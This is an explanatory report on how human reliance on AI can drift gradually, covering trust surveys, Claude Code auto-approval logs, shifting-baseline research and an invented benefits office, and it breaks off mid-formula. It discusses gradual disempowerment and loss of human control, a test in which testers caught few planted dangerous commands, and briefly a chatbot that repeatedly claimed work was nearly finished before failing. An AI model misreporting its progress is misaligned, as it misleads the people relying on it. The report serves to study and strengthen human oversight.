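# Gradual drift in reliance on AI: how it goes unnoticed, where to draw a line, and why it is hard to reverse

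## What gradual drift in reliance means and where the worry comes from

Gradual drift in reliance on AI is a change in how much people act on what AI systems produce that happens in small steps, without anyone deciding on the overall change. A student asks a chatbot to check the grammar of an essay, a few months later asks it to suggest a better opening, and by the next year asks it to write the outline. A hospital uses software to sort referrals by urgency and has a nurse look over the order. Later she looks it over only on quiet days, which are rare.

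Each step toward greater reliance usually has a decent reason, such as an improved tool, a shortage of time, or fifty checks in a row that found no problems. The worry is that these steps may add up to an arrangement nobody would have accepted at the outset, and that by the time anyone looks at the whole, they may no longer think of going back.

Much growing reliance is also sensible. Hardly anyone re-adds a column of figures that a spreadsheet has summed, and an accountant who insisted on doing so would waste the client's money. So growth in reliance is not, by itself, much evidence of a problem. Anyone judging whether their own reliance, or their organisation's, has gone too far first needs to say what has changed.

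### Trust, reliance, dependence and deference

For a driver who uses satellite navigation, *trust* is an attitude, the expectation that the route on the screen will be a good one. *Reliance* is a behaviour, such as turning left when the device directs her to. *Dependence* is a state in which she would be much worse at getting across town if she lost the device. *Deference* means accepting the system's judgement instead of forming her own, so a driver who defers has no opinion on whether the ring road would be quicker.

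Trust, reliance, dependence and deference often occur together, but they don't have to. A driver who knows the way can trust her navigation device completely and still leave it switched off. A tourist late for a train may follow one he doesn't trust at all because he has nothing better. A taxi driver who learned the streets before the device existed may rely on it every day for years and still do nearly as well when it fails, so he relies on it without depending on it. He also relies on it without deferring to it if he compares the suggested route with what he knows of the roadworks and takes it because he agrees.

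None of the four words implies that reliance is good or bad. A city depends on its water mains, for example, and is right to. *Overreliance* is a criticism, since it means accepting AI output that one should have checked or rejected. Nobody can apply it without some idea of how good the output was and how much effort checking would have taken.

The distinctions matter because people often treat evidence about one of these things as evidence about another. A survey in which people report more trust in chatbots than last year doesn't show that they check less. A doubling of usage in a year doesn't show whether anyone would struggle if the service closed.

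### Three claims that need separate evidence

The worry about drift is that reliance on AI changes in small steps, goes unnoticed, and becomes hard to reverse. These three claims are usually presented together, but they don't have to occur together. A firm that dismisses its translators and switches to machine translation over a weekend has taken one large, visible step, which may be very hard to undo. A man who asks a chatbot for recipes slightly more often each month may never notice the change, but could easily stop. A software team might chart its growing use of AI every week, approve of the trend, and still become unable to ship anything without it.

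Each claim therefore needs a different kind of evidence. Showing that the change came in small steps requires regular measurements of behaviour over a long period, because a before-and-after comparison looks the same whether the change took one day or five years. To show that people didn't notice the change, a record of what they did must differ from a record of what they believed they were doing. Testing whether the change is hard to reverse requires cases where people tried to go back or an outage forced them to.

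Modern biologists report that the story of the frog that sits in slowly heated water until it boils is false, and that a frog in warming water grows restless and gets out if it can. The story is the usual support for the claim that people don't notice gradual drift, but only evidence about people can show whether they miss slow changes in their own habits.

Even if all three claims are true of a given drift, that does not show the drift was bad. Reliance on household electricity probably fits them, more or less, and few people want to give it up. A case against a particular drift must also show, for example, that people came to trust the system more than its reliability justified, or that they lost an ability they had reason to keep.

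### An old worry

All three claims are older than computers. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a remote country whose people have destroyed their advanced machinery. Its chapters on machines grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", an article Butler published as Cellarius in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863. The narrator translates the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to act. Its author fears the speed at which machines are turning into something else, rather than any machine that already exists.

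The treatise predicts that bondage will come "by imperceptible approaches", because custom is powerful and the change is so gradual that it never shocks people's sense of what they are owed. It also says that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price.

The treatise is more specific about reversal, and this is the best part of its argument. In its account, suddenly withdrawing steam power would cause a general breakdown, as though the population had doubled overnight with no additional food, rather than return society to its condition before steam. Steam allowed the population to grow, and the old methods cannot feed the larger population. In modern terms this is hysteresis, in which a system does not return to its old state when the old conditions return. The treatise concludes that rebelling against the machines will bring terrible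 suffering now and worse if delayed. The Erewhonians do rebel, and the narrator hears that the civil war halved their numbers.

This passage should be read with caution, because Butler was writing satire and the same treatise credits a potato in a dark cellar with a certain low cunning. The argument also has a central gap. The treatise concedes to its opponents that people will be better off under the machines than they are now, and replies that its writer would lose all self-respect if he believed that another kind of being could surpass his own. This gives a reader who does not share that horror no reason to object. Later versions of the worry have the same gap when they describe a loss of control in detail but leave out what people lose by it.

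The twentieth-century version of the worry comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over seventeen years. Two American newspapers printed the manifesto under duress, hoping to end the attacks. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the magazine *Wired*, reprinted a passage from it about humanity drifting into dependence on machines. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had come across the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but felt compelled to confront the reasoning in this passage.

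According to this argument, as society grows more complicated and machines more capable, people let machines make more of their decisions because the results are better. People do not choose to hand over power, and machines do not seize it. At some point the decisions that keep everything running become too complex for people to make intelligently. After that nobody can switch the machines off, because people depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

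A sensible person could knowingly make every handover described here, so the argument doesn't depend on drift going unnoticed. It depends on the handovers being irreversible, and the passage skips too many steps in reaching that conclusion. It goes from people letting machines decide to people being unable to decide, and leaves out the possibility that someone kept trained staff, older equipment or a second supplier along the way. Like the treatise in *Erewhon*, it covers only a sudden withdrawal. A society that took decades to become dependent might need decades to stop, which would be much less drastic than suicide, though it could still be expensive.

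Joy put these ideas to his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer who had cofounded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Hillis replied that the changes Kurzweil predicted, in which humans would merge with robots, would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He seems to have been at peace with the prospect. Someone worried about drift could accept the same forecast and find it alarming. They would disagree with Hillis about whether getting used to a change is any evidence that the change is all right.

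### The modern statement and what experts make of it

AI researchers now discuss a version of this worry that concerns whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that small improvements in AI could undermine human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. People have some influence through voting and choosing what to buy. They have more because employers, governments and cultural institutions cannot function without human work, thought and consent, and so have to give people some of what they want. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, that need shrinks and people lose the influence it gave them. The paper adds that losses in one area feed losses in another, since economic power shapes politics and culture, and that the result could be irreversible in practice. The argument depends on AI continuing to improve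 and replace people, but not on any AI system seeking power. A critic writing in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption that such gradual scenarios share, sometimes without stating it.

Between September and November 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk, including "overreliance and unsafe use", for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used a three-round Delphi study, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may then revise their own. Overreliance and unsafe use came eighth when the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them for the next five years, and twentieth by expected severity.

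The two rankings come from different people answering different questions. All 272 experts could choose any risk as a top concern, but severity ratings came only from those who said they knew about the risk, which for overreliance was 111 people. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked risks that stood out to them from outside their own field, or may have weighed concerns that the severity scale misses. The scale ran from negligible to catastrophic, with markers such as deaths and financial losses, and its designers concede that these are easier to picture for a security disaster than for a gradual social shift. Overreliance might therefore have ranked twentieth because the scale is badly suited to measuring slow harm. The ranking might equally be correct, and overreliance might do less damage in five years than cyberattacks do.

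The category doesn't fit this report's subject well. It combines treating AI as human, trusting it, relying on it and becoming emotionally or materially dependent on it, so an expert thinking of a lonely teenager with a chatbot companion and another thinking of a hospital's triage software scored the same item. Delegating key decisions to AI fell under a separate heading, loss of human agency.

The written comments address drift more directly. One expert described overreliance as evolving silently, reinforcing itself and becoming extremely difficult to reverse once institutions have absorbed it. Another thought that people lose their suspicion over time because generative AI is almost accurate, and come to trust it with everything. These are informed opinions, but the panel's members may worry about AI more than other specialists do. Their comments are a reason to test these claims, which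 the study was not designed to do.

### A running example: the benefits office

The following example is invented because real organisations rarely keep the records needed to answer the question. In a benefits office, an AI system reads each application for public support and drafts a decision, which a caseworker approves, changes or rejects. Some caseworkers check the draft against the claimant's file before approving it, while others approve it without checking.

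The office tracks its *unchecked acceptance rate*, the share of AI outputs that staff act on without verification. The underlying rate starts at 20 per cent and rises by one percentage point a month, so it is 20 + *t* per cent after *t* months and 80 per cent after 60. Monthly readings scatter around it by chance, depending on which claims came in and who was on leave. The standard deviation of this scatter is 4 points, four times the monthly rise. If the scatter follows a bell curve, about two readings in three fall within 4 points of the underlying rate.

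| Months since the start | Underlying unchecked acceptance rate | Drafts checked, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80 |
| 12 | 32% | 68 |
| 24 | 44% | 56 |
| 36 | 56% | 44 |
| 48 | 68% | 32 |
| 60 | 80% | 20 |

If someone had proposed at the start that four in five drafts go through without being checked against the file, the manager would have asked for a trial and probably for legal advice. Nobody ever proposed it, and the underlying share of unchecked drafts changed by at most one percentage point between monthly meetings. Random variation would often have hidden even that change.

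The rate measures reliance, not trust or dependence. A caseworker with forty more drafts in the queue may approve one despite doubting it. Whether the office has become dependent would be clear only if the drafting system went down and staff had to decide claims from the files again.

It also leaves open whether anything has gone wrong. Perhaps the drafts improved year by year, the checks stopped finding errors, and caseworkers spent the time saved on difficult claims, in which case claimants are better served at 80 per cent than they were at 20. Or perhaps the drafts are no better than on the first day, and staff have learned that skipping a check brings no complaint, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. The office's monthly readings would be the same either way.

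## What to measure: stated trust, actual use, checking and unaided ability

The benefits office tracks a single number, and a manager worried about drift would want more. She could ask caseworkers how far they trust the drafts, count how many claims go through the drafting system, and track how often staff open the claimant's file before approving. She could also switch the system off for a morning to see how well they decide claims without it. The four measures often change independently, and stated trust, the easiest to collect, predicts the other three poorly.

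### Stated trust

Much of the evidence comes from software developers, who took up AI early. Several companies survey them every year. One of these, the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, has asked about AI tools since 2023. The share of respondents using them rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 62 per cent in 2024, according to its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), and to about 79 per cent in 2025, according to its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025).

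Developers' trust in AI fell in a year when many more of them started using it. The share who trusted the accuracy of its output dropped from 43 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025, and another 46 per cent actively distrusted it, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025). Anyone who measured reliance by trust would have wrongly concluded that developers were relying on AI less.

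It is unclear whether trust kept falling in 2026, because Stack Overflow changed the question. In 2025 respondents rated their trust on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) they chose a statement about when they trust AI. The largest group, 48 per cent, said they trust output they can easily verify, and only 6.6 per cent trusted AI for many tasks including important decisions. The company counts 87 per cent as having some trust and calls this a huge increase from 31 per cent the year before (its own 2025 page gives 33). But a developer who trusts only what she can verify might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. Favourable attitudes to AI tools rose only from 60 to 62 per cent, so a near-tripling of trust is hard to believe.

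The question about use also changed in 2026, as Our World in Data notes in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), and Stack Overflow recruits its volunteer respondents mainly through its own channels. However, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) compares answers to a question whose wording did not change. It reports that daily use of AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, rose from 14 per cent in the 2025 survey to 37 per cent in a separate survey in April 2026.

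A survey by Sonar asked the same developers about use, trust and checking. Among those who had tried AI coding tools, 72 per cent used them every day, as the Japanese technology site @IT reported in *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026). Only 4 per cent fully trusted AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48 per cent said they always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's record). Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it gains if developers worry about AI-written code. Full trust is also a strict standard, and a careful engineer might not fully trust a colleague's code either. Even so, many of these developers must sometimes have committed code that they neither fully trusted nor checked.

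The general public shows a similar split. In 2026 only 9 per cent of Americans told Pew that they were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, while Gallup found that the share of workers using AI daily at work had grown from 4 per cent in 2023 to 15 per cent. Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* compares the two polls and notes that separate surveys can't show how many of the people who worry about AI also use it.

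### Why people rely on what they don't trust

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of whom used chatbots daily. Between April and July 2025, participants kept video diaries, and the researchers interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours each. Participants did not need a chatbot to be reliable in order to keep using it.

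One of them, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it because she credited it with helping her in much bigger ways, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student was also unmoved after getting a made-up figure in some investment advice. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said.

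This makes some sense. A salesman in the study explained that the tool was worth the risk if an error was unlikely and would do him little harm. People can reasonably rely on something unreliable when its mistakes matter little, and several participants seem to have made roughly that calculation. But the benefit they weighed against the risk was often a feeling of being more capable, which may or may not have matched any real gain.

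Beacock and colleagues also saw enthusiasm and use surge early and suddenly, and later errors barely reduced them. This differs from an older theory, which holds that trust in machines builds through repeated good performance and drops after failures. If this pattern is common, a person's reliance may begin with a jump rather than in small steps.

Google funded the study, which is a reason for some caution, but the sample is a larger problem. The researchers recruited people who already used chatbots every day, so people who had quit after a bad error were unlikely to take part. The interviews therefore show that people can keep relying on chatbots after errors, but not how often this happens.

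### How much people use AI

Counting users works well at first but stops being informative once nearly everyone uses AI. The software company JetBrains found in 2026 that 96 per cent of working developers used at least one AI tool on the job, the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). That share can hardly rise further, even if developers come to rely on AI more.

The hours people spend with AI and the share of work they do with it can vary more. The AI company Anthropic says users of Claude Code, a tool in which its model Claude writes and runs software, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In the JetBrains survey, more than half of the developers who used coding agents did over 60 per cent of the past month's development tasks with them. Inc. Russia reported that in an August 2026 survey of 705 developers by the software firm BairesDev, the share who used AI to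 write at least half of their code had risen from 12 to 42 per cent in a year.

An institution can measure its own use in the same way. Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1 per cent of the company's research and development work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. That rise is hard to call gradual. In the invented benefits office, the unchecked acceptance rate takes 25 months to rise as much as Claude's share did in six. Each decision behind Claude's growing share may have been small, such as letting the model run one more kind of experiment, but two estimates six months apart can't show that. The company was measuring the change, so it didn't go unnoticed. But when reliance grows this quickly, people may notice every step and still have no time to test one arrangement before the next replaces it.

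The estimate is limited by its reliance on ratings from Anthropic's own models. People still supervised the work that Claude led, but the estimate measures only how much work the company hands over, not how closely anyone checks the results. A developer who has AI write all her code and reads every line has the same usage figures as one who reads none of it.

### How often people check

Checking is closer to what people worry about, but self-reports may not show how thorough it is. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 people in the United States and Europe for a 2026 report on code review. According to Inc. Russia, 82 per cent said that staff still checked most or all AI-written code by hand. Yet 58 per cent understood only the general purpose of the code, and another 11 per cent mostly looked at whether it ran and passed automated tests.

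Usage logs record what people do, which avoids the problem of asking them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used logs from Claude Code. Until recently, Claude Code by default asked the user's permission for each action, such as running a command. Users could instead switch on full auto-approval, and they could interrupt it at any point.

People who had used the tool for fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20 per cent of sessions on full auto-approval. The share rose gradually with experience and passed 40 per cent by about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops).

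One reading is that people stop supervising as they get comfortable. Anthropic favors the view that experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when something needs correcting. It also reports that among its own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. On that account, people supervised less because there was less to correct.

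The interruptions are evidence that somebody is watching, but weaker evidence than they look. About a third of them supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because the user had all the help she needed. Even experienced users left about 91 turns in 100 uninterrupted, and we can't tell from the logs whether a user followed those turns closely or was away. We also can't tell from the averages whether the people who interrupt are the same ones who auto-approve.

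Comparing new users with experienced ones can also mislead. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had run about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start, so some of the apparent change in habits could be due to lighter users being missing from the experienced group.

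The same study shows that a manager who tracks only the median turn length can miss a change in use. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median stayed at around 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic points out that the increase was smooth even as new models came out, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, along with better technology.

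Newer figures suggest that both readings of the February study were a little generous to the users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts and started a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts bypassed altogether. The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully users checked, since a perfect reviewer would reach it if 97 commands in 100 were harmless. The company therefore also paid for a test in which 1,053 professional testers each worked through a coding session where one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. They caught it 13.6 per cent of the time. The catch rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

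The testers were working in an artificial environment, where a mistake would have had few consequences for them. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison, an outside commentator, pointed to the 11 per cent that the check missed, but agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe.

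If real users even roughly resemble the testers, those who approved each action were never checking much, so moving to auto-approval gives up less oversight than it appears to. The benefits office may likewise overstate how much checking it does if it counts a draft as checked whenever a caseworker ticks a box.

Approval rates from later in 2026 will be harder to interpret. On 14 August the supplier made the automated check the default for new sessions on the main individual and team plans, which moved a great many people to it at once. An organisation that tracks these rates should record the dates of such changes, or it will mistake a supplier's decision for a change in its own staff's behaviour.

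### How well people do alone

Experiments that remove the AI measure unaided ability directly. People's own estimates of how they would manage without it are not very reliable, though they take less time and money to collect.

*Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) drew on interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. When asked whether AI creates dependence, nearly all said that in general it does, but nearly all denied that it had happened to them. One described colleagues as hostages to a prompt and his own use as a way of learning. The two exceptions were a developer who was afraid of feeling lost in more complex situations and another who said that merely having to switch from Claude to GPT, a rival model, would wreck him.

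The denials may be true. Most of these developers said they used AI where they could judge the result and avoided it where they couldn't, which is a decent safeguard if they follow it. But at least one developer, working on a financial project, had let AI implement a business rule he didn't understand, and the client found the mistake.

More experienced people may judge juniors more harshly than juniors judge themselves. In a survey of 1,000 developers by the software company Adaptavist, seven in ten worried that junior developers were becoming too reliant on AI, according to ITPro's *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology*. The 13 interviewees, whom the researchers found largely through personal contacts, may have been unusually careful, or they may have judged themselves too generously. Only a test of their work without AI could distinguish between these explanations.

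People can also be badly wrong about whether AI is helping them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and estimated afterwards that it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

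The slowdown is out of date as a guide to AI, because the tools came from the first half of 2025 and are far weaker than today's. The misjudgement is more worrying. These were experts doing familiar work who had just worked both with and without AI, and they still thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down. It would be unwise to assume that caseworkers can tell by introspection how much they need their AI drafts. But the trial did not test whether using AI had made anyone worse at working without it. Such comparisons are also getting harder to run, and by 2026 METR was struggling to recruit developers who would agree to work without AI.

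The benefits office could ask its caseworkers to decide 50 old claims with known outcomes, without AI drafts. A poor score would show that the office would struggle in an outage. Showing that anyone had lost a skill would also require an earlier score from the same people on a similar test, because a recent recruit may never have had the skill. A good score on a quiet morning is weak evidence that the staff could clear a full day's queue by hand.

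### Telling appropriate reliance from overreliance

None of the four measures shows whether people accept the right outputs. For that, researchers who study AI advice have a person answer first, then see the AI's answer, then decide. They look only at the cases where the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right, and calculate two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of all those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
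- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of all those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

A person who used advice perfectly would score 100 per cent on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A low score on the first means someone is ignoring good advice, and a low score on the second means they are giving up correct answers for bad advice, which is overreliance.

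Suppose the benefits office audits 200 claims in this way, each with a decision to pay or refuse, and audits another 200 a few years later. The table gives invented counts for the first audit and two possible versions of the second.

| | First audit | Later, if the drafts improved | Later, if staff deferred more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker and draft both right | 120 | 150 | 120 |
| Caseworker and draft both wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
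| Caseworker wrong, draft right: switched to the draft | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Caseworker right, draft wrong: kept own decision | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 20 of 40 |
| **Final decisions that match the draft** | **153** | **177** | **177** |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Correct final decisions | 167 | 173 | 167 |

In both versions of the later audit, caseworkers accept the draft on 177 of 200 claims, up from 153. In one version, the drafts have improved. Caseworkers treat disagreements as they did before and accept more drafts only because more are right, so six more claimants get the correct decision. In the other, the drafts are no better, but caseworkers defer to them more and now abandon their own correct decision half the time when a draft contradicts it.

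The deferring office still gets 167 claims right, the same as at the start. Its caseworkers used to reject half of the good corrections in the drafts, and now they accept nearly all of them. This gain exactly offsets the harm from overreliance. Whether the new arrangement is worse depends on which mistakes matter more, but in both rates, wrongly refusing someone's rent money counts the same as wrongly approving a small payment.

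These audits have practical difficulties too. The office needs to know the right answer to every claim, which may take a second, slower review. Caseworkers who must commit to a decision before seeing the draft will probably think harder than usual, so the results will overstate how well they normally perform. And as the drafts improve, cases where the caseworker is right and the draft is wrong become rare. The middle column has only ten, so a single changed decision would move relative self-reliance by ten percentage points. The office could plant some wrong drafts, much as Anthropic's testers encountered a planted command, provided someone removed every one before it reached a claimant.

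## What to compare with: why slow change is missed and how it can be caught

After three years, the unchecked acceptance rate in the benefits office is 56 per cent. It looks steady compared with the previous month's 55 per cent, and like growing use of a helpful tool compared with the previous year's 44. But the share of drafts nobody checks has nearly tripled from 20 per cent at the start. The manager's conclusion depends on which earlier rate she uses as her *baseline*.

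She will probably use a recent one, because she remembers it and it is in last month's report. Research on fishing and weather suggests that other people do the same. None of the studies of slow change described below tested people's use of AI, so applying them to caseworkers is an analogy.

### Comparing with the recent past

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named the problem in 1995, in "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". He argued that fisheries scientists treat the fish stocks they find at the start of their careers as normal and measure losses from there. Their successors start with smaller stocks and do the same. Because each generation records only the modest decline since it started, nobody records the total.

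Pauly's paper reported no experiment, but evidence from fishers in the Gulf of California later supported its argument. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large species had once been common.

This mechanism works through staff turnover. A caseworker who joins the benefits office in month 48 finds her colleagues approving 68 of every 100 drafts without checking them, and she never saw how the office used to work. In an office with high turnover, the old standard could disappear within a few years even if no one forgot it.

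People who stay may also change their idea of normal. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets that mentioned weather in each county each week, and compared that week's temperature with the local average for the same week in 1981–1990. Some places had warmed or cooled more than others since then, so the researchers could compare reactions to the same departure from the old average where it was new and where it had become common.

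In cold conditions, people tweeted more about the weather when it was colder than the old average, but the effect disappeared in places that had been that cold for more than five years in a row. The effect faded even faster for hot, humid weather, though those estimates are less precise. The pattern fits people judging the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, and giving the most recent of those years the most weight.

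Moore and colleagues tested whether people who no longer remarked on unusual cold had also stopped being bothered by it, by measuring the mood of tweets that did not mention weather. Unusual cold and humid heat still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure. This is the study's most useful result for anyone worried about drift, because it separates getting used to a change from being unharmed by it. If caseworkers have stopped remarking on unchecked drafts, their silence is weak evidence that the drafts do no harm.

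The study has limits even as a study of weather. Someone may notice a fifth cold winter without thinking it worth a tweet. The study also covered less than three years, and it compared places with different histories instead of following the same people as their surroundings changed.

### Whether slowness itself makes people more accepting

Judging by the recent past would make slow change hard to see. A stronger claim, with much weaker support, is that people will accept a bad situation if it arrives gradually, even though they would have rejected it if it had arrived all at once.

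An experiment in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) seems to fit the benefits office very closely. In the paper's first study, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected estimates of the money inside. The jar always held about $10. For half of the participants, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14.

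Participants earned 4 per cent of every estimate they approved. To approve one, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. The computer checked one approval in ten and fined participants $5 if the estimate was outside that range. In the last six rounds, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. Participants who had seen the estimates rise gradually approved 52 per cent of them, compared with 24 per cent for those who had seen a jump.

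This result should no longer count as evidence. In February 2025 Max Bazerman reported that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it did not confirm the original results, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He was writing on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data.

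Harvard has since revoked Gino's tenure after accusations that she falsified data in four studies, according to GBH News' *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake-up call* (2025). That doesn't show that anyone falsified the penny-jar data, but the failed replication is reason enough to set the result aside.

Some evidence points the other way. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports four experiments on whether minor corruption leads people into serious corruption. Participants were more likely to engage in severe corruption when they had the opportunity straight away than when they had first engaged in minor forms. These experiments concern people's own conduct, while a caseworker approving a draft is judging work that someone or something else produced. They still count against assuming that small steps always take people further than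 one large step would.

A change that took five years won't show up in a comparison with last month. That is reason enough to watch slow change closely, and the argument shouldn't rest on the idea that people are especially tolerant of it.

### When the standard moves too

Comparing with an old figure helps only if the new one measures the same thing. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) first describes an experiment in which 21 Harvard students saw a series of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers reduced the share drawn from the blue half of the range for some of the students, in steps from 50 per cent to 6 per cent. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at 50 per cent didn't change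 their judgments.

The shift was hard to prevent. It appeared in students who knew in advance that blue dots would become rarer and in those whom the researchers asked to be consistent. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants reduced the shift but did not remove it. The researchers found the same pattern when people looked for threatening faces and for unethical research proposals. When they made blue dots more common, raising their share from 6 to 50 per cent, people became less willing to call a borderline dot blue.

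Levari and colleagues also tested whether the speed of the change mattered. In an experiment with 37 students, blue dots became rare either gradually or all at once, and the students' judgments of what counted as blue shifted by about the same amount. The effect therefore comes from how common blue dots are, and doesn't support the idea that gradual change is especially hard to see.

It could still distort the office's records. If caseworkers record their own checks, and thorough checks become rare, they may start counting a quick glance at the claimant's file as a check. The recorded rate of unchecked drafts would then rise more slowly than the real rate. A reviewer who sees fewer wrong drafts each year may also start counting clumsy wording as an error, and so miss how much the drafts have improved.

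The shift could also go the other way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that many studies, mostly of visual search, have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment, who approved most of the dangerous commands planted among harmless ones, seem more like these searchers than like the students with the dots. Neither body of research is a safe basis for predicting which way a caseworker's standard will move.

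The measurement is safer if it depends less on her judgement. The office could define a check as opening the claimant's file before approving the draft, which the software can log, although a reviewer may open a file without reading it. To measure errors in the drafts, the office could mix some old drafts with the new ones and have reviewers rate them all without knowing which is which. If reviewers now count as errors things they accepted three years ago, their standard has changed, and the office can correct for that.

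### A moving baseline in arithmetic

An automatic alarm can have the same fault as a manager who remembers only the recent past. Suppose the office's software compares each month's unchecked acceptance rate with a running average, and sounds an alarm if the rate is more than 12 points higher. That is three times the standard deviation of the monthly scatter, a common choice. After each comparison, the software updates the average:

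new baseline = old baseline + *w* × (reading − old baseline)

The weight *w* sets how quickly the baseline follows the readings. With *w* = 0.25, the baseline moves a quarter of the way towards each new reading.

Now let the underlying rate rise by *d* points a month. At first the readings pull ahead of the baseline. But the baseline rises each month by *w* times the gap, so the wider the gap, the faster the baseline climbs. Eventually it climbs as fast as the readings do. At that point *w* × gap = *d*, so:

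gap = *d* / *w*

With *d* = 1 and *w* = 0.25, the gap settles at 4 points and stays there however long the drift lasts, even though the rate climbs 60 points in five years. The gap would stay above 12 points only if the rate rose by more than 3 points a month, which would take the office from 20 to 80 per cent in under two years.

Random variation will still push the gap over 12 points about once every 33 months on average, so the alarm would probably sound once or twice in the five years. The gap would almost always be back under the limit the next month, and a manager could reasonably attribute the alarm to an unusual month.

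Human memory may work in a similar way. If people judge the weather against the average of the past two to eight years, and those years have an average age of, say, four, their idea of normal stays four years behind steady warming, however long the warming continues. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of the twenty-first century with high greenhouse gas emissions. In these simulations, the United States became much hotter than it was in 1981–2010, but the average year was only slightly warmer than the moving baseline, and 26 per cent of years were cooler than it.

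A slower baseline does better. With *w* = 0.05, the gap approaches 20 points and passes 12 in month 18. With *w* = 0, the baseline doesn't move.

### A fixed baseline and a running total

With the baseline fixed at 20 per cent, the 12-point limit catches the drift. Without scatter, the reading in month 13 would be 33 per cent, 13 points above the baseline, which would trigger the alarm.

This alarm still looks at one month at a time. Six months in a row at 5 points above the baseline would not set it off, although six such months together are much stronger evidence of a change than one. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method that adds the evidence up, known as the cumulative sum. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, from the documentation of a statistics program, describes it as useful for small shifts such as a gradual drift. Each month, the office updates a running total *S*:

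*S* = max(0, previous *S* + reading − baseline − *k*)

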